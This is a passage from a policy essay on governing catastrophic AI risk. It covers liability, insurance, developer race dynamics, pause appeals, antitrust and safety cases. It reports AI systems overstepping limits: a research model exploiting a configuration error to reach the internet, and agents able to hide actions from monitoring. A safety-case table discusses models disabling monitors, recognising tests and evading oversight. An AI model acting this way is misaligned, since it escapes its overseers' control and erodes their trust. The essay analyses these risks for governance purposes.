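American courts would find this hard to accept. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. In the clinical trial example, the punitive award is 200 times that loss. They also have no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that never happened. Weil would prefer legislation, and in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* he discusses putting some of the money into an AI safety fund. That would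 reduce the windfall to participants and might make the awards easier to defend.

### Insurance before release

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy its model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough money to replace one. The requirement could also apply to training. Insurers would take on much of a regulator's role, and a company would have to convince people who would lose money if it was wrong about the risks.

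Suppose the law required $100 billion of cover against the 0.1% risk. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $100 million. Without the requirement, a start-up with $1 billion in assets would face an expected cost of $1 million, so insurance would raise its cost about a hundredfold. The expected cost to the company with $1 trillion would rise only from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. Compulsory insurance would therefore change the behaviour of small developers much more than that of giants. The main effect on a giant would be that it had to pay something before the disaster and let an outsider examine its model.

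AI developers could increase the amount available by agreeing to share the costs of accidents, as American nuclear reactor owners do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each owner buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than one owner's policy covers, all of them contribute up to a fixed limit. The two layers now provide roughly $16 billion. If five AI developers each promised $100 billion towards a disaster caused by another, the company with $1 trillion could draw on $400 billion from the other four. Victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe would still receive only 14% of their losses. But the developers would have a reason to monitor each other's safety, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do.

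The Price-Anderson Act also limits what reactor owners have to pay, and Weil thinks a similar limit would be a mistake for AI. Liability rules for nuclear plants can concentrate on compensating victims because regulators already know how to make the plants safe. Nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so he wants developers and their insurers to keep facing the threat of paying for the worst outcomes.

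Insurers sell some AI cover today, but for much smaller losses. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Other insurers have been withdrawing from the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies, starting in January 2026.

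### Pricing agency

Boddy and Joseph, who would score an agent's rigidity, independence and persistence, also want insurers to charge more for agents with higher scores. The basic premium would be:

premium = chance of a claim × average size of a claim

Suppose a coding agent that asks before every payment causes one $50,000 claim in 500 years of operation, and the same agent without supervision causes one in 50 years. The annual premiums would be $100 and $1,000. Many customers would pay the extra $900 to avoid checking on the agent every evening. That would be a reasonable choice if those claims were the only danger.

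If the unsupervised agent also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, its premium doubles to $2,000. But an insurer with 100,000 such customers would expect such a loss only once in ten years, so it could easily go several years without one and conclude that $1,000 was enough. A competitor that ignored the rare disaster would also win customers by charging half as much.

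Insurers would need evidence that the agency score predicts claims. They would also need access to the agent's permissions and activity records, because a customer could buy cover for a supervised agent and then stop supervising it. The scores would have to come from a standard set of tests, because developers would otherwise choose the tests that made their agents look most obedient.

Insurers would also have to know whether many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If one flaw makes every copy fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in a thousand years. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion available to survive the bad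 year, so it may exclude the risk instead.

Insurers cannot price the risk of a catastrophe from claims records alone. An insurer relying only on a record with no catastrophes would need about 3,000 years of comparable operation to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below 0.1%. It would therefore have to use the same capability tests and expert estimates as a regulator. Weil argues that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such estimates, and that an insurer at least has its own money at stake.

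### What an audit is worth in California

California considered offering legal protection to developers that passed a private safety assessment. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier draft of the bill under which certification might have protected developers from civil liability. A later draft, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

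Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Certification therefore no longer provides a safe harbour, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

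An audit could still influence a negligence case. A favourable one would help the developer argue that it had taken reasonable care, while a critical one that the developer had ignored would help the claimant. Under the institute's catastrophic harm bill, the audit would not affect whether the developer had to pay. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the law he sponsored a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The framework is voluntary, so few developers may use it, especially if an unfavourable report could end up in court.

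At the same time, Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

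The legislature's caution about legal protection is understandable, because if a certificate guaranteed protection, developers would look for the most lenient auditor and auditors would have a reason to be lenient to win business. But companies won't have much reason to seek a certificate with little legal value. The state could resolve this by assigning the auditor itself, or by letting a court withdraw the protection if the developer had concealed evidence or the auditor had missed something obvious.

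### Proving the cause, and harm beyond repair

Even a company that could pay damages may never have to, because claimants must show that its model caused the harm. Suppose a terrorist succeeds in making a biological weapon with help from a model that made success ten times as likely. There is a 90% chance that the attack would have failed without the model, so a civil court could find the model responsible. But if the model made success only 1.5 times as likely, that chance falls to one in three, and a court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would reject the claim. The developer could therefore owe nothing for any such attack, even though a third of them would have failed without its model.

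Much of the evidence is also inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs. To preserve such evidence, the institute's product bill would require developers to keep test results and activity logs for at least six years. If the records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

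A record-keeping rule does not make a company carry out the tests. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new dangers, since whatever they find may become evidence against them. Strict liability reduces this problem, because the company pays whether or not it knew about the danger. The punitive damages Weil proposes could bring the problem back, since the company's own estimate of catastrophic risk would be the best evidence for a large award. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate the dangers before anyone is hurt.

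In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Daniel Filan raised the simplest objection, that if AI destroys the world, it is too late to sue. Weil agreed that no award could compensate for extinction or for a disaster that stopped the courts from functioning. He relies instead on deterrence, because a company can respond to the expectation of liability before it trains a model, especially if the legislature has announced the rules and an insurer has already billed the company.

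That works only if the company believes the danger is real, or depends on an insurer that does. A founder who is certain that a model is safe will not worry about damages, and one who expects superintelligence to transform the world may not care about bankruptcy. Courts also won't hold a company liable for some of the harm it helps cause. In one of Weil's examples, Meta releases a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's rushed system injures people. A court would not hold Meta responsible for starting the rush.

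Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas worries instead that fragmented state liability rules will stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that the federal moratorium Frazier favoured would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. The institute's catastrophic harm bill would spare most small developers, since few can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

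Weil still wants liability at the centre of AI policy, because he doubts that regulators can write good safety rules for a technology that its own developers do not understand. But he writes that no set of rules would ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models beyond a certain capability threshold, an exception that supporters of a prohibition could quote.

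## Why would a company stop at a line while its rivals go on?

Liability makes a company consider the harm it might cause. But a company deciding whether to stop at a threshold also has to consider what it would lose to a competitor that kept going. That loss can outweigh even a genuine fear of accidents or a large fine.

### A game between two developers

Imagine that developers A and B each have a model just below a capability threshold, and that no law makes them stop there. The table gives A's expected profit in billions of dollars, after expected losses from accidents. The figures are invented, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

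| A's choice | B's choice | A's profit if it expects small losses from accidents | A's profit if it expects large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 8 | 8 |
| Stop | Go on | 2 | 1 |
| Go on | Stop | 12 | 7 |
| Go on | Go on | 5 | 3 |

If A expects small losses, it does better by going on whatever B does. It earns 12 instead of 8 if B stops, and 5 instead of 2 if B goes on. B reasons the same way, so both go on and earn 5, although each would earn 8 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading laboratories in July. Their leaders were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow, but none could slow down alone without losing too much.

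A law can make stopping worthwhile if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from going on

Company A gains $4 billion by continuing past the line if Company B stops, but only $3 billion if B continues too, so A is most tempted when B obeys. If the regulator has an even chance of detecting and proving a violation, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion to deter A. Proof is necessary because a regulator that only suspects a violation can't impose the penalty.

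The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $2.1 billion for a company with a turnover of $70 billion. If a prohibition carried the same fine, it would deter that company only from gains below $2.1 billion, even if detection were certain. With a 50% chance of detection, it would deter only gains below $1.05 billion. The company turns over about $8.1 billion in six weeks, so a six-week head start would be worth the fine if it brought in profits equal to about a quarter of that turnover. To deter the $4 billion gain in the table with a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than 11% of annual turnover.

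Heavier penalties can deter a company even when it is much less likely to be caught. If a court dissolved a company worth $1 trillion, as the Sanders–Casar bill would allow, the owners could lose so much that a 1-in-250 chance of dissolution would cancel the $4 billion gain. But the owners would have to believe that a court would do it.

The last column of the table describes companies that take the danger more seriously. There, A does better to stop if B stops (8 rather than 7), but it still does better to go on if B goes on. These companies need no penalty, but each needs to be confident that the other has stopped. With these figures, A should stop only if it thinks the chance that B has stopped is above two-thirds. That confidence is harder to reach with more competitors when any one of them could spoil the result. If A has four such rivals and each is 90% likely to keep its word, the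 chance that all four do is only 66%, just short of what A needs.

An executive's public support for a slowdown doesn't show which column is closer to the truth, because A earns more in both columns when B stops.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the table, in which the worst result for a company is to stop while its rival goes on. A long lead reduces that risk because the company can stop without falling behind.

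The summer's security incidents nevertheless led both leading companies to stop some of their work. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of that month, announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks).

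OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

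Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment (how well they behave as their developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic may extend the delay if its safeguards aren't ready in January.

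These were real losses, and no law required the companies to accept them. The episodes are therefore evidence against the prediction that a company in a race will never stop. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop at a line when it had a lot to lose by stopping. Most of the pauses followed a security failure, which a company has commercial reasons to fix, because thieves could steal its models and its agents could harm potential customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their work in the same weeks of August, so neither had to let the other race ahead. Both also kept selling new models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month that it delayed the next model.

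Each company also decided for itself when to resume. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI restarted, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

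The government also interrupted releases in 2026, regardless of whether the companies were willing to fall behind rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

### Appeals for a joint slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported more than 1,200 signatories, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated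 AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it as a request to prepare for later coordination. That request makes sense if companies are in the last column of the table, where they would stop if they could check on each other.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the industry should slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons, the growing use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

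1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. This step matters most for the game, because evaluators inside every company could tell the others whether a promise to slow down was being kept. But Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A rival relying on those evaluators would have to allow for the possibility that they could miss a broken promise.

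Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, with today's models to study, could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the general objection to pauses that nobody knows what to do with the time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a law. One would limit the speed of AI research done by AI, by making a developer with a much more capable model wait before using it to improve the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the initial wait as 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait that exempts work on safety and security.

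If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a 14-day wait is about an eighth of a doubling, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths. The wait sets the developer back less than these figures suggest, because its staff can keep using the previous model. The exemption could also become a loophole, because an agent that repairs the training software for a safety experiment also repairs it for the next commercial model.

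Under another principle, close to the threshold rules discussed so far, a government agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no levels. He wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. But he thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits would be lost, and he believes AI can be built safely. Zvi asks whether Amodei would still object if every country and company took part. The answer matters because even an agreement that everyone obeyed would have little appeal to a company that did not want to stop when its rivals did.

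The White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is expected to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

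None of the Accord's four layers sets a level of capability at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. Because each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, a competitor may learn nothing from the audit and has no more reason than before to trust that the company is holding back. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law.

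### Can a good reputation pay for the delay?

Amodei also hopes that competition can reward caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

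In the table, this would add to A's profit from stopping. An extra $3 billion would be enough to change A's decision if B went on, and an extra $4 billion if B stopped. Skilled researchers are scarce, so the effect may be large for a cheap practice such as publishing a risk report. But a candidate who admires a company for delaying a model may still prefer to work on the most advanced model. Amodei himself acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that the rivals then race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

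Anthropic's share price is early but unreliable evidence of whether investors reward caution. Actualno reports that the shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have been betting on Claude's sales. Mynavi News notes that Amodei's essay announcing the delay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from other companies, and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

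### Permission to slow down together

American antitrust law makes it harder for companies to stop together because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could call an agreement to slow AI development a restriction on output or innovation. An existing law on joint research gives such agreements only partial protection.

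Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so their requests may have been wider. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

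Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were describing different kinds of cooperation. In 2014, American regulators said in a statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A company that warned its rivals about a flaw in a testing environment could probably rely on the same reasoning. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a joint pause requires. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has invited the laboratories to bring him their concerns.

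*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines how the law might treat Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. If a model showed dangerous capabilities in a test, its developer would pause and other developers would be notified. Work would resume only after researchers had analysed the danger and the developers had met certain safety thresholds. In one version, companies make no commitments and pause only under public pressure, which raises little antitrust concern. In another, they sign a contract to hire an outside tester and pause if a model fails.

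The contract raises more legal doubt than an exemption, but it could change the companies' incentives more, because an exemption would only make the agreement legal. In the first column of figures, A would still gain $4 billion by breaking the agreement, so with a 90% chance of detection, the contract would need a penalty of more than $4.4 billion. In the last column, the exemption might be enough by itself if evaluators could confirm that everyone had stopped.

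Many antitrust officials distrust the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Companies allowed to discuss when to train their next models could also learn enough about each other's plans to keep prices high. An exemption could limit this risk by covering only named safety measures for a fixed period, with officials present at the meetings. A law imposing the same delay on every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to agree on anything.

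### Who gains from a slowdown, and who has to wait

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If a credible evaluator costs that much, a start-up could not afford one. A safety programme costing $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but less than a thousandth of the revenue of one earning $70 billion. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies. That would spare most small firms, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

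Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar worry but reaches a different conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that competition pushes companies towards danger, and wants to stop giving so much power to the head of whichever company is winning.

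Established companies have a commercial reason to prefer a speed limit to a fixed line. If every company has to improve at half its former speed, the leader stays ahead and its lead lasts twice as long, whereas if they all have to stop at the same capability threshold, the others catch up while the leader waits. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is more plausible for a speed limit than for a fixed line.

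A slowdown would also harm people who would have benefited from the technology sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a year's delay postponed treatments that would save a million lives a year, a million more people would die. Counting only lives, the delay would still be worth it if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed a billion people by more than 0.1 percentage points. The number of deaths from the delay would probably be lower, because laboratory work and clinical trials would still take time, and researchers could keep using existing models. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and if companies spent the year preparing to train faster afterwards, it might not reduce the risk at all.

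## What would count as a broad scientific consensus, and who would declare it?

If companies stopped at a threshold, somebody would have to decide when they could start again. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would lift its prohibition once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, along with strong public buy-in. It does not specify how to recognise that consensus, so a legislature that copied its wording would still have to decide whose opinions count, what those people must agree on, how many of them must agree, and who announces the result.

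### Who has to agree, and on what?

Whether a consensus exists can depend on which experts are asked. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures. About 82% said yes, compared with 97% (75 out of 77) of the specialists actively publishing on climate change. The specialists would have met a legal threshold of 95% agreement, but earth scientists as a whole would not have.

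It seems harder to trust the specialists on AI than on climate. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that want to build the next ones, and many who study loss of control chose the subject because they were already worried about it. Asking all computer scientists would reduce the influence of both groups, but it would add thousands of people who have never worked on a large model.

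The claim is also ambiguous. An expert might think that a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, that researchers already know how to build one, or that a particular company's plan will succeed. Only the last is a good reason to let that company proceed, and whether it is true depends on the company's competence and honesty as well as on science.

Experts also need to know what "safely" means. Two researchers could both estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether that is safe. A better question would include a number, such as whether the chance that people lose control is below 1 in 10,000. But experts may decline to answer it. ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) reports that Alice Friend, representing Google at a New York City Council hearing in October, saw no sufficiently rigorous scientific basis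 for precise probabilities of some catastrophic risks. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company publishes estimates of how likely certain threats are, though he called the process intricate.

### Four procedures

An assessment panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could declare a consensus. The IPCC's scientists review published research and state how confident they are in each finding. Government delegates then approve the main summary line by line, by consensus. In 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It called human influence the likely main cause of recent warming in 2001 (a probability of at least 66%), very likely in 2007 (at least 90%) and extremely likely in 2013 (at least 95%). These percentages are the probability that the finding is true, not the share of scientists who agree, so a statute that set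 a percentage would have to specify which kind it meant. The IPCC's findings are hard to dismiss because so many scientists and governments have accepted them, but the panel took 23 years from its first report to reach 95%.

A survey is much faster. The regulator could ask several thousand researchers the same question and declare a consensus if enough of them agreed. Anonymity would protect respondents from pressure by their employers. But most would spend only a few minutes on the question and would not have seen the developer's confidential evidence. If the result had legal force, researchers who wanted development to stop might also exaggerate the danger, and those with shares in AI companies might play it down.

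Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an advisory board of experts would give the new department what Sanders and Casar call "independent scientific and technical advice", but the department could ignore it. In November 2020, a Food and Drug Administration advisory committee voted on whether the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was good evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The agency still approved the drug seven months later, and three committee members resigned.

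Finally, a licensing body could review a safety case from each developer and grant or refuse permission based on whether the case met a published standard. Nobody would have to measure how many scientists agree. Governments license nuclear plants in a similar way, but this procedure would replace a broad consensus with the judgement of perhaps a few dozen officials. A legislature could combine the procedures by requiring a large majority of an independent panel to confirm the licensing body's approval.

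### What the existing bodies can decide

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is AI's closest equivalent to the scientific half of the IPCC. About 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries back it. Its first two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, summarised the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The report contains no policy recommendations and cannot authorise or forbid anything.

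The United Nations has its own scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Minkara, its 40 members come from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their terms run until February 2029. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and allows it to add briefs on particular subjects. The UN limits the panel's work to non-military AI.

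Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that this panel required broad scientific agreement before including a finding in its preliminary report of July 2026. The report weakens the case for lifting a prohibition soon. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, Bengio said at its release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase.

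An annual report may be too slow for this purpose. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, so it would grow three- to eightfold between reports. The panel can respond faster with shorter briefs. It published one on the attack on Hugging Face on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

The EU's scientific panel has more legal influence. It has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can alert the European Commission if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information or test the model. But the panel cannot clear a model for development.

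In the United States, the obvious candidate for a licensing body is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Supporters of that arrangement think it could bring the centre more money and attention, but it would be hard to present the centre's verdicts as independent science. Its budget is $10 million a year, enough for two full examinations at the hypothetical price of $5 million used earlier.

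### A short safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough in "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a case for running a model in a sealed data centre may not justify releasing it to the public. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer would also have to explain why training a system was safe enough.

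Suppose a company wants its own staff to use a new model for three months, and its main claim is that the model will not secretly work against the company's controls during that time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is examining four claims of this kind at OpenAI. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them. The table puts them in simpler words and adds invented examples of evidence for and against each.

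| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A review of the training tasks and how the company scored them | A task in which the model scored higher by disabling a monitor |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | No attempts in 10,000 tests that gave the model an opportunity | Signs that the model recognised the tests |
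| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of its work so far | Missing records |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Monitors caught 99% of the examples that testers planted | A model that can plan without writing the plan down |

If the company runs 10,000 tests that resemble real work and the model never attempts subversion, the company can be 95% confident that the model would attempt it in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 tasks. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.) But if staff give the model a million tasks a day, it could still make about 300 attempts a day, and monitors that caught 99% of them would miss three. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one attempt could do, so the company also needs evidence about what the model can access.

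Multiplying the two percentages could make the case look stronger than it is, because the same weakness can defeat several claims at once. A model that had learned to hide its intentions might both behave well in the tests and evade the monitors.

A safety case helps experts reach agreement because a sceptic has to point to a particular claim, and the developer can respond with an experiment that tests it. But writing one can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A licensing body should therefore pay some of its experts to argue that the developer is wrong.

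### Who has to prove it?

Miotti objects that AI companies' policies reverse the burden of proof normal in high-risk industries. Under those policies, a company can keep developing a model until tests show that it already has dangerous abilities. He would put the burden back on the company.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the answer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Given a finding like this, development can continue if opponents have to prove danger, but must stop if developers have to prove safety.

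The usual argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they choose to create the risk. They also have the evidence. Only the developer can produce the training records for the first row of the table, so if outsiders had to prove danger, the developer could win by withholding them. However, a developer might fail to prove that a harmless system is safe because nobody had invented a good enough test, and society would then lose the system's benefits.

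OpenAI accepted part of this argument on 28 September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that making such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

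卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure, which OpenAI was then introducing internally:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
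4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

The company also needs a plan for stopping every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

These rules are stricter than the Statement in one respect, because a single senior leader can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi says he would ideally extend the veto to the company's board and technical staff. He praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks can't cover unknown ones.

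On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other outside assessors. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These assessments would give a scientific panel much better evidence than a company's press release, but less than a regulator could demand.

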